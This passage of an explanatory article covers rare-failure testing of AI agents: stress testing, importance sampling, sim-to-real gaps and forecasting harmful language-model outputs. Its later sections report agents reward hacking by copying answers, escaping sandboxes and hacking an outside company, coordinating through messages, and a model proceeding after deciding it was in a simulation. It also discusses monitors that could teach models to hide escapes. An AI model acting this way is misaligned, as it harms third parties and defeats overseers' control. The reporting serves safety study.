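independent runs. With a correlation of 0.1, the 512 runs of one policy are worth 512/52.1, or 9.8, independent runs, and all eight policies together are worth about 79. More runs of the same policies hardly help, because each policy can never be worth more than $1/\rho = 10$. A ninth policy would add almost ten.

Putting 79 into the rule of three gives a limit of 3.8 per cent, about 50 times the limit for 4,096 independent runs. This is only a rough guide because, as Bay and Yearick point out, the formula is exact for the precision of an estimated rate but not for the chance of seeing at least one event, which depends on how the rates vary between groups. If the policies' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the limit is about 1 per cent. At that average rate, most policies would hardly ever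 fail and a few would fail often. About 69 per cent of policies would get through 512 runs without a failure, and the chance that all eight did so would be 5 per cent.

The correlation matters here because all these limits concern the average policy that the training method produces. If the engineer has already chosen one of the eight policies, that policy's 512 runs are independent evidence about it, provided that their starting conditions were drawn independently. Those runs put its failure rate below about 6 in 1,000. Running the chosen policy 4,096 times without a failure would lower the limit to 7 in 10,000 again, but that limit would not apply to the next policy that training produces.

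### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

An engineer can find failures with far fewer runs by choosing the starting conditions instead of drawing them at random. But it is hard to know which ones to choose when the agent almost never fails. Uesato and colleagues used failures from earlier in training, when the agent failed much more often. They expected those failures to have happened in situations similar to the ones where the trained agent still fails.

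One of their tests used a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. It trained for about 300,000 episodes, and the finished agent typically fell once in 110,000. Their search works as follows:

1. During training, the program records the starting posture of each episode, how far training had got and whether the humanoid fell.
2. A neural network learns from these records to predict the chance of a fall from the starting posture and the stage of training.
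3. To test the finished agent, the program draws many starting postures at random and picks the one with the highest predicted risk. This is quick, because it doesn't involve running the agent.
4. The agent runs from that posture. If it stays up, the program draws a new set of postures and tries again.

The network only has to predict which postures are riskier than others. It would still pick the same postures if it overestimated every risk a hundredfold.

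| Test | Random starts | Chosen starts | Typical saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes | 3,100-fold |
| Simulated driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 198-fold |

These figures are the average number of episodes needed to find one failure, for the median agent of five. In the humanoid test, the time needed to find a failure fell from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network.

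A simpler search reruns the finished agent from every start that made it fail during training. This typically took about 10,000 episodes for the humanoid. It found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those particular postures but not all similar ones. The network can generalise to postures that never came up in training. But if the finished agent fails in a way that earlier versions did not, perhaps because it has learned a fast new movement, the records contain no example of that failure and the search will probably miss it.

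### From a search to a failure rate

An agent that falls after 33 carefully chosen episodes might be dangerous or might be very reliable. To find out how often it fails in ordinary use, the engineer has to correct for the choice of starts. The standard method is importance sampling, which gives each run the weight

$$W(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of start $x$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs.

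Suppose 1 per cent of starts are risky, and the agent fails in one risky start out of 100 and never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary runs would contain one failure on average. If the engineer makes half the starts risky, 10,000 runs contain about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/10,000, or 1 in 10,000 again. The two estimates agree on average, but an estimate based on 50 failures varies much less than one based on a single failure.

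Uesato and colleagues prove that the best way to estimate the failure rate is to sample each start in proportion to its frequency in ordinary use multiplied by the square root of its failure probability. If two starts are equally common but one is 100 times as risky, it should be sampled ten times as often. Using their learned network in place of the true probabilities, they needed 15,000 humanoid episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. In the driving test, the figures were 750 and 11,000. The savings are much smaller than in the search for a single failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, not just the easiest to find.

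If the network overlooks a kind of failure, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose that in the example, one start in 10,000 looks harmless but always leads to a crash. The true failure rate would then be 2 in 10,000. Since half the test runs go to the risky starts, 10,000 runs have a 60 per cent chance of never including this start. The estimate would then be about 1 in 10,000, with nothing in the results to show that it was too low. If the start did come up once, the estimate would jump to about 3 in 10,000.

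As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random result if it includes several failures. This takes at most twice as many runs as random testing alone. It protects against a useless network, but not against a failure too rare for either test to find.

### Searching for the likeliest accident

Some accidents depend less on how a run starts than on a series of small disturbances along the way, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) trains a second agent to make the system under test fail by producing such disturbances, while keeping them as likely as possible. Likelihood matters because a disturbance that is extreme enough can nearly always cause an accident. An engineer learns little from finding that a car crashes when an oncoming car swerves into its lane at the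 last moment.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the second agent adds errors to the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position. The agent learns in these steps:

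1. At each moment it chooses an error and receives the logarithm of that error's probability as its reward. Since logarithms of probabilities add up where the probabilities multiply, the total measures how likely the whole series of errors is.
2. If the truck collides, the run ends with no penalty.
3. If the truck doesn't collide, the agent receives a penalty that grows with the smallest distance between the two vehicles. A near miss therefore scores better than a wide one, so the agent can improve before it has caused any collision.
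4. The agent adjusts its choice of errors to raise its total reward, and the process repeats.

Warner and colleagues also tried a method for finding a wider variety of failures. It starts with 500 random series of errors, keeps the 30 per cent that brought the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model to produce similar series, and repeats the process with the model's output.

| Method | Test runs | Share ending in collision |
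|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Generative model | 300 | about 3% |

Both searches also needed 1,000 training runs, and tuning the stress test took about 4,500 more, so the advantage over random testing is smaller than it looks in the table. The percentages also don't show how dangerous the truck is, because the searches selected errors that cause collisions. Only the random test gives a direct upper bound on the failure rate. By the rule of three, 2,000 runs without a failure mean that the rate is below 1.5 in 1,000, with 95% confidence, for this manoeuvre and this amount of sensor error.

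The stress test found many similar collisions, a problem Warner and colleagues call mode collapse, so an engineer who fixed the weakness it found could easily leave others in place. Its series of errors were also far less likely than those from the generative model. Lee and colleagues say that such searches cannot prove that no failures exist. The searches can also miss any accident whose cause isn't among the disturbances the agent controls, such as a burst tyre when the agent can only falsify positions.

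Of the nine collisions that the generative model caused, Warner and colleagues classify four as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than its maximum of 7 m/s² to prevent them. But on average, the required braking exceeded this limit only 0.23 seconds before the collision. A truck that had started to brake earlier might have avoided some of these four, so they may not all lie beyond the failure boundary.

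A variant by Lee and colleagues gives better evidence of whether a failure was avoidable. It runs two systems in parallel simulators and searches for disturbances that make one fail but not the other. They used it to compare a new aircraft collision avoidance system with the one it was due to replace. If the older system survives the same situation, the new system's failure was avoidable.

### Training on rare starts that the agent could survive

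Even after a rare failure has been found, ordinary training is bad at teaching the agent to avoid it, because training improves the average result over all starts. If one start in 1,000 is an icy road on which only immediate braking prevents a crash, a policy that always crashes there loses at most a thousandth of its average score. In a batch of 1,000 rollouts, typically one would contain the icy road, and the other 999 would determine most of the update.

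Difficult starts also need more practice than easy ones. So and colleagues, who studied the car that must not hit the car in front, show this with a chain of decisions in which one wrong action ends the episode in failure. An untrained agent that picks the right action half the time completes a chain of three decisions once in eight attempts on average, but a chain of ten only once in 1,024. The policy updates are also noisier for the longer chain. With the same number of attempts at each chain, the agent learns the longer one more slowly.

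Training on the worst start instead of the average one doesn't solve the problem, because the worst start may be one that no policy could survive, such as driving too fast in a snowstorm to stop in time. Every policy then has the same worst result, so training can't improve it. The agent should practise on the hardest starts it could survive, but nobody knows beforehand which these are.

So and colleagues' method, feasibility-guided exploration, learns which starts are survivable while it trains the policy:

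1. The program draws starts from three sources: the ordinary distribution, starts that it currently estimates to be hopeless, and a rehearsal list of survivable starts that the policy handled badly.
2. The policy runs from these starts and learns from the results in the usual way.
3. Every start from which the agent stayed safe goes on a permanent list of survivable starts.
4. A classifier learns to recognise survivable starts from a mixture of this list and the latest runs.
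5. The program picks the start on the permanent list where the current policy seems most likely to fail, and adds it to the rehearsal list.

The mixture in step 4 corrects for crashes that the policy could have avoided. Suppose a certain kind of start appears ten times in the sample from the permanent list and ten times in the latest runs, where the agent survived twice. Using the latest runs alone, the estimated chance that the start is survivable is 20 per cent. The mixture also counts the ten survivable examples from the list, which raises the estimate to 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. A start that no policy can survive never gets onto the list, so its estimate stays at zero.

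In one test, a one-legged robot had to avoid falling through a small gap between two platforms. Once the robot could handle the flat ground, the program devoted a third of all starts to the gap, and the robot learned to stay safe there. A competing method that also favours informative starts chose the gap too rarely, and its robot kept falling. Across all their tests, So and colleagues report more than 50 per cent better coverage of difficult starts than the best existing method. They counted a start as survivable only if at least one of the compared methods had survived it, so the result excludes starts where every method failed.

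The method assumes that nothing in the environment is random, so it treats one safe run as proof that a start is survivable. If the road had patches of ice in random places, a single lucky run could put a nearly hopeless start on the permanent list. The program may also waste many runs on hopeless starts, because it can't distinguish them from starts the agent hasn't mastered yet.

Practising rare cases can make an agent worse at common ones. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple classification task and two training sets of equal size. The set with more varied rare cases raised accuracy on unfamiliar rare cases from 45 to 77 per cent but lowered accuracy on ordinary cases from 92 to 71 per cent. The paper's method for robots therefore keeps the original policy for ordinary situations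 and trains a specialist for risky ones, using a learned risk score to choose between them. The method reduced failures by 59 to 67 per cent in simulated walking and object handling. It depends on the risk score, since the specialist can't help in a dangerous situation scored as ordinary.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

A company may test a language model on 1,000 requests and then release it to users who send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures at the larger scale from tests in which none occurred. They can do this because a model's answers to the same request vary. The model may refuse a request 999 times and give a harmful answer the next time, so even a request it has refused every time so far has a measurable risk.

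Their method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of requests, such as 1,000 attempts to obtain dangerous chemical instructions.
2. For each request, estimate the probability $p$ of a harmful answer. The tester can sample many answers, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model.
3. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and keep the ten highest.
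4. Fit a straight line to these scores against the logarithm of their rarity, and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a $10^{-6}$ chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a $10^{-4}$ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. By extending the line, the method assumes that the exponent will shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then have an exponent of 2.67, or about 1 chance in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 would have about 1 chance in 60.

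Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts for dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, and 34 per cent were too low. The method is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but not to certify that a model is safe.

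The total risk can be high even if no single request is very dangerous. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63 per cent.

The forecast assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones. This assumption fails when attackers change their approach after each refusal or users find new uses for the model. The line is based on only ten scores, so it also depends on which requests were sampled. If a few unusual requests work in an entirely different way and none of them is among the 1,000, the line doesn't account for them.

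Other methods estimate the risk of a single request when harmful answers are too rare to find by ordinary sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling with a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the real model would give it one time in a million, each harmful answer gets a weight of 1/100,000. A thousand samples then contain about 100 harmful answers, enough for a good estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also uses importance sampling, drawing from a distribution in which failures are more common. Its motivation is the spread of agents that run code and manage files, since even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen often if a billion people used them. Both methods can underestimate the risk if the real model can fail in a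 way that rarely appears in the samples.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second model. The program generates many answers in parallel, pauses at intervals, and shifts computation towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to turn harmful. It estimates this from the model's internal activity, so it would tend to neglect an answer that shows no sign of harm until the last few words.

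## When failing in a copy is harmless, and when it is not

A search for rare failures is designed to cause as many of them as possible. Engineers usually justify this on the grounds that the failures happen in a copy, where they do no damage but the agent can still learn from them what to avoid. OATML, a machine learning group at the University of Oxford, compares the idea to knowing that a hot oven is dangerous to touch, even in an unfamiliar room. In the same way, an agent that learns about a danger by failing in simulation can avoid it in new environments.

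The argument rests on five assumptions:

1. The copy behaves like the world near the failure boundary.
2. The runs cover the situations that matter.
3. The program recognises failures and counts them as failures.
4. The agent acts in the copy as it would act outside.
5. Nothing the agent does in the copy affects anything outside it.

If the copy isn't sealed, the harm happens during the run. The other assumptions concern what the agent learns, so if one of them is false, the harm comes when the agent is in use.

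### A copy with the wrong brakes

Suppose the simulated car can brake at 5 m/s² but the real one only at 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the simulated boundary is 40 m from the wall and the real one is 50 m from it. An agent that brakes at 41 m never crashes in the simulator, but on a real road it hits the wall at about 30 km/h. An agent that brakes at 80 m stops in time in both. The simulator's error is therefore harmless when the agent brakes early but can cause a crash when it brakes near the boundary, and training pushes it towards the boundary whenever driving fast for longer earns more reward.

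*SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested several policies for moving objects with a robot arm, both in simulation and on a real robot. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Paired simulated and real episodes had the same outcome 56 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the policy. Of the 67 pairs that disagreed, 57 were successes in simulation and failures on the real robot, so the simulated runs alone would not have shown those failures.

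A policy called GR00T N1.7 put a single object into a bin in all nine simulated episodes but in only three of nine real ones. One cause was that the real plastic bin weighed far less than the simulated one, so the robot could easily push it out of place.

The gap can be larger in assembly work, where success depends on contact forces. According to *CoRMA* (2026), an existing method, FORGE, was nearly perfect at two such tasks in simulation, but with a real robot it succeeded in only 25.0 per cent of trials at meshing gears and 12.5 per cent at inserting a peg. The exact rates are uncertain because the real tests had only tens of trials, but the small sample can't explain a drop this large. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), an agent trained in simulation failed almost completely on a real-world version of its task, with a normalised score below 0.03.

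*SO-101 Bench* advises treating a simulated success rate as an upper bound on the real one. That is sensible for its own simulator, but other simulators can underestimate the real rate. *F4R* (2026) reconstructed eight real tasks in simulation and compared 24 policies, each trained on 10, 30 or 50 demonstrations. Simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.76, so the simulated rates account for a little over half of the variation in the real ones. When hanging up a cup, the policy trained on 50 demonstrations succeeded in 80 per cent of real attempts but only 20 per cent of simulated ones. An engineer who drew this policy's failure boundary from the simulated runs would have marked as failing many states that the real robot can handle.

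| Task | Success in simulation | Success with a real robot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object into bin (GR00T N1.7) | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 | *SO-101 Bench* |
| Meshing gears (FORGE) | nearly 100% | 25.0% | *CoRMA* |
| Inserting a peg (FORGE) | nearly 100% | 12.5% | *CoRMA* |
| Cup onto coaster (50 demonstrations) | 76% | 95% | *F4R* |
| Hanging up a cup (50 demonstrations) | 20% | 80% | *F4R* |

#### Making the copies disagree with each other

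The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which gives each copy slightly different physics in the hope that the real world falls within the range. If the simulated brakes vary from 3.5 to 5.5 m/s², an agent that has to stop in every copy learns to start braking at least 57 m from the wall when travelling at 20 m/s. It also stops in time in a real car with brakes of 4 m/s². It would still crash if worn brakes managed only 3 m/s², and it brakes earlier than it needs to in a car with good brakes.

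*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) supports this reply. It measured simulated success across 4,096 heavily randomised copies. The policies that transferred well to a real robot often did better there than in simulation, because many of the copies were harder than reality. Several competing methods had high success rates in simulation but did not transfer reliably. Randomisation can therefore produce a policy that works, but it makes the simulated success rate a poor way to identify that policy. It also covers only the properties that somebody decided to vary. Varying the weight of the bin would probably have helped GR00T N1.7, but someone would first have had to suspect that the weight mattered.

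Real data can correct such errors. Chen and colleagues' robot lost 10 to 13 percentage points when it stopped practising on real demonstrations, and Seo and colleagues repeatedly corrected their simulator after trying the policy on a real robot. The real data can come from a run that doesn't fail. Braking the real car once from a safe 100 m and measuring where it stops is enough to show that the brakes slow it at 4 m/s² rather than 5.

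Sometimes the copy is already good enough. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) tested a controller for a small boat that collects floating waste. The boat attempted 15 goals under each of 14 conditions, first in simulation and then on the water, for 210 trials in each setting. It reached all 15 goals in 23 of the 28 sets of trials. Four of the five exceptions came from two conditions in which the boat's actuators behaved very differently from the ones in training. Both conditions caused failures in simulation and on the water, so the simulator had correctly shown where the controller was weak. The other exception was a single missed approach on the water.

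All these comparisons use success rates, which reveal little about the kind of failure. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, notes that two policies with the same success rate can differ in robustness, and that some failure modes are critical in real use. If a robot drops one cup in ten both in simulation and in reality, this measure shows no gap, even if only the real cups land on someone's foot.

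### New rooms, same lava

Even with a perfect simulator, researchers would still have to decide which situations to simulate. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, studied this problem in a favourable case. Only the layout changed between training and testing, while the simulated world and its danger stayed the same.

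The world was a five-by-five grid with one lava square and one goal. The agent received +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping onto the lava, and nothing if it did neither within 50 steps. In the harder version, it could see only the three-by-three area around it and uncovered the rest of the map as it moved. After training, it had one attempt at each new layout. Kenton and colleagues counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching the lava as a catastrophe.

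The standard agent was a deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that estimates the value of each action so the agent can choose the best one. After training on 1,000 layouts, it still walked into the lava in some new ones. Agents could do this even if they performed perfectly on every layout they had trained on. Ignoring walls, there are 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 ways to place the agent, lava and goal on the grid, so 1,000 layouts cover only about 7 per cent of them. The agent had met lava many times but had not learned to avoid it in every position.

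Kenton and colleagues tried two main changes:

- **An ensemble.** They trained nine networks separately, from different starting weights, and averaged their estimates. In one of their examples, a single network would have stepped into the lava because it overrated that move, but the average of the nine was low enough to prevent it.
- **A blocker.** They trained a classifier on the records of training to predict whether an action would end in catastrophe, which makes it a simple safety critic. If the agent's preferred action looked too dangerous, the program tried the next best one, and if it rejected every action, the episode ended.

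Both changes reduced catastrophes, even with few training layouts. In the paper, however, the agent with only a blocker solved fewer new layouts than the standard agent when there were more than 100 training layouts, possibly because the blocker also rejected harmless moves. According to OATML's summary, the changes did not reduce the share of layouts the agents solved.

The improvement did not carry over to CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents separately on between 10 and 200 levels, and combining their decisions did not significantly reduce the number of falls into lava. A jump takes about five steps and the agent can't change course in the air, so an agent in mid-air above lava can't recover from a mistake it made several steps earlier. OATML suspects that combining the agents also made their behaviour less coherent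 from one step to the next, which matters more when a manoeuvre takes several steps.

The five agents were more useful as a warning system. With 10 training levels, disagreement between their value estimates helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead, so the program could have alerted a person to intervene, though this would be too late if the agent was already in the air and about to land. Disagreement helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, and less when the agents had trained on 200 levels.

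Running more copies works for small worlds. Kenton and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which 10,000 training layouts of a similar grid were enough for perfect results on new ones. Choosing where each copy starts, as Uesato and colleagues did, makes each copy more informative. But both remedies require a simulator that can generate the relevant situation, and nobody can list everything that users will ask of a language model. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) writes for OpenAI that some failures appear only across the full range of real use, despite extensive testing beforehand. This is a developer's judgement, not a measurement of how many failures testing misses. Sheahan's remedy is to have a reasoning model examine how users respond and work out what went wrong, which means that a user encounters the failure before the developer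 finds it.

### Failures that score as successes

Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for a clean floor and incurs a cost for every broken vase. Scratching the floor changes neither number, so a run that cleans the floor and breaks no vases counts as a success even if it leaves scratches. A program that compares good runs with bad ones will class that run as good. If pressing harder cleans faster, training will make scratches more common, and running a thousand copies in simulation won't reveal the problem, because none of them will record a scratch as a failure.

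This has happened in language model training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was told to recreate a software package. The agent obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a reward in a way the designers did not intend. In one training run, OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and tested the limits of their tools, and that training then reinforced this behaviour.

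Comparing attempts at the same task makes the problem worse if the task is impossible. Suppose seven agents try honestly and fail, and an eighth cheats and gets the reward. Because GRPO gives the most weight to a lone success, it would strongly reinforce the cheating.

Faulty tasks are not rare. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of these environments for problems that included exploitable rewards, broken tasks and configuration errors. It returned the flagged environments to use only after repairing them. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking.

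To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own real environments that rewarded cheating or could be made to. It then put the model through simulated security tests in which another language model imitated the responses of the outside world. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated third parties. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that unrecorded cheating can lead to dangerous behaviour elsewhere. It does not show how much of that behaviour a normal training run produces, because the faults were far more concentrated than in ordinary training. Anthropic suspects that remaining faults contributed to its own incidents in 2026, but does not regard them as the only cause.

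Some harms don't show up in any single run. On 4 July 2026, sustained activity by many agents took down one of OpenAI's internal services. A safety cost calculated separately for each run might have recorded nothing unusual, because the damage came from the agents' combined activity.

Both companies now check more than the final result. OpenAI is adding graders that assess how an agent completed its task and reward it for stopping safely when the task is broken. Anthropic reviews its environments automatically and has people judge the ones that the system flags. In some cases, these reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in training. Reviewers, like cost functions, would also miss a harm that nobody has thought of.

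### Agents that take the world for a test

Unlike a simulated walking robot, a language model can pick up clues from its instructions and surroundings that it is in a simulator, and its behaviour can depend on them. After its July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure. The model's tendency to attack could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A failure boundary mapped in the bare test set-up would therefore be much too pessimistic for the product.

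The opposite error, mistaking the real world for a copy, is more dangerous. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when it actually had access. One model, Mythos 5, reasoned that its planned action would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and went ahead. Another recognised that its target was real and continued. A third, the newest, stopped when it recognised that its target was real. These were different tests, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better. But they show that an agent allowed to do damage in a copy may do the same damage in the real world if it can't tell the two apart.

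### When the copies are not sealed

A simulated car can't leave its simulator, because its actions are only numbers in a physics program. An agent that writes and runs code, however, issues real commands to a computer. Its copy of the world is a sandbox, an isolated machine meant to keep those commands from affecting anything else. Containment depends on how well people have built and configured the sandbox, and several sandboxes failed in 2026.

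#### OpenAI in July

The first breaches happened while OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, which it began in May and June 2026. In many of the environments, the agents had no permission to use the internet or contact each other, but they managed to do both. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after repairs.

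The attack on an outside company came from those evaluations, in which OpenAI was testing its models, not training them. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. From 10 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and got into its internal messaging. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), thousands of agents got out of the sandbox and hundreds took part in the attack.

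OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, nine days after the agents had obtained Hugging Face credentials. By then Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day. It estimates that the monitoring it uses now would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach. At the time, it monitored agents' reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these evaluations.

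Running the agents in parallel made the failure worse. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task, but the agents left messages for each other, so the rest could use a weakness that one of them found. Properly separated copies learn nothing from one another's escapes. Impossible tasks also contributed, because many parallel attempts at an unsolvable problem give agents many chances to look for some other way to the answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

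OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Since disclosing the attack, OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of further incidents from before 20 July. According to Kahn, some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. The agents do not appear to have disclosed anything that was not already public in the American cases described in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one case, without being asked, they reposted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet.

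#### OpenAI on 20 September

The next incident happened during training, a month after OpenAI announced its new safeguards. An agent working on an information-search task reached the internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. The consequences appear to have been slight, but the incident tested whether the company could stop a run in time.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause the activity in response to the most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

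Detection time had fallen from days to minutes, but the means of stopping the run had failed. The delay matters more with parallel runs. If a thousand agents share a sandbox design with a gap, a delay of two and a half hours gives them 2,500 agent-hours to exploit it.

OpenAI paused training for a second time and stopped all use of its most capable models while it worked on the sandbox. It also decided not to resume training that model. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that reinforcement learning restarted on 1 October, with internet access barred for the most advanced models. On 22 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

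#### Anthropic's evaluations and its pause in training

The three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July all came from evaluations. After OpenAI's disclosure that month, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations. The earliest dated from April. A misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the internet connection open, so the models had not broken out of anything. In four of the runs, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it released harmful software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed.

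Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six, so spot checks are a weak defence against rare breaches of containment. Training with many parallel runs helps find rare failures, but it also makes it more likely that at least one run will breach containment through a rare gap in the sandbox.

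On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, which deliberately gave the model internet access. Anthropic temporarily stopped its cybersecurity evaluations and, separately, paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The second pause was a precaution, since none of these incidents had occurred in training. When the company reported on it on 31 August, most training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called such pauses a good first step but wanted predictable and verifiable limits across the industry instead of case-by-case decisions.

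During the pause, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks escape attempts and ends the task. It had to adapt this monitor for training to avoid teaching the model to evade it. An agent that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it can improve its score by either giving up the forbidden behaviour or hiding it, and nothing in the reward favours giving it up. This limits how far a developer can treat escapes the way the rest of the method treats crashes, as examples of failure to learn from.

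Both companies have since cut their agents off further. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic ended live web access for its internal evaluations, after Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in the company's internal use. Removing internet access makes a sandbox easier to seal, but it also makes the sandbox less like the world in which the agent will work.

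### Where there is no harmless copy

For some tasks, a copy can replace only part of the real system. Doctors can test a dosing rule on a simulated patient, and engineers can let an agent run a simulated power grid, but the simulations include only what they already know. At some point the agent has to act on real patients and grids. Parallel runs then lose their main advantage, because each added run raises the chance of harm, following the formula for the chance of seeing a failure.

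On the water, the waste-collecting boat missed once in 180 approaches, excluding the two conditions with mismatched actuators. The miss came in a condition that also interfered strongly with the boat's actions. If that rate held, a fleet of 100 such boats making 180 approaches each would miss about 100 times, which would leave some litter in the water. The same rate would be unacceptable for a machine that gives injections, and testing a hundred of them at once would cause harm a hundred times as fast.

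Going slowly is also safer in real trials, but it takes longer, as with the car that creeps towards the wall. Suppose a new dosing rule would harm one patient in five. If doctors try it on ten patients at once, it harms two on average before anyone has seen a result. If they treat one patient at a time and stop at the first injury, it harms at most one. But if each result takes a month to appear, ten trials take ten months.

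Robots that share a policy also share its faults. If a company installs an update on 1,000 delivery robots overnight and the policy overestimates their braking power, all of them have the fault the next morning, and the first crash may come too late to prevent others. Testing the update on ten robots first would put fewer people at risk and would probably still reveal a fault that common. Decisions that affect a whole power grid can't be tested this way, because there is only one grid and a failed trial can cut off everyone connected to it at once.

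Copies are still useful in these settings, because an agent can learn to avoid failures in simulation instead of on a real patient or road. The remaining failures are those the simulator modeled incorrectly, left out or did not record. For these, the agent needs methods that avoid failure while it is still learning.

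## What it means to stay safe while learning

When developers say an agent learns safely, they can mean that its average cost stays below a limit, that its chance of failure stays below a limit after every policy update, or that it never leaves a set of states or policies known to be safe. These promises allow very different amounts of harm. Suppose a car trains for 10,000 episodes, with an update after every 100, and the limit is one crash per 100 episodes.

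| What happens in training | Expected crashes | Average within the limit? | Risk within the limit at every update? | No crashes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of episodes end in a crash until the tenth update, none after that | 100 | yes | no | no |
| 1% of episodes end in a crash throughout | 100 | yes | yes | no |
| The car always stops in time | 0 | yes | yes | yes |

The CMDP formula promises even less, because its limit applies only to the finished policy.

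### Counting the cost of training itself

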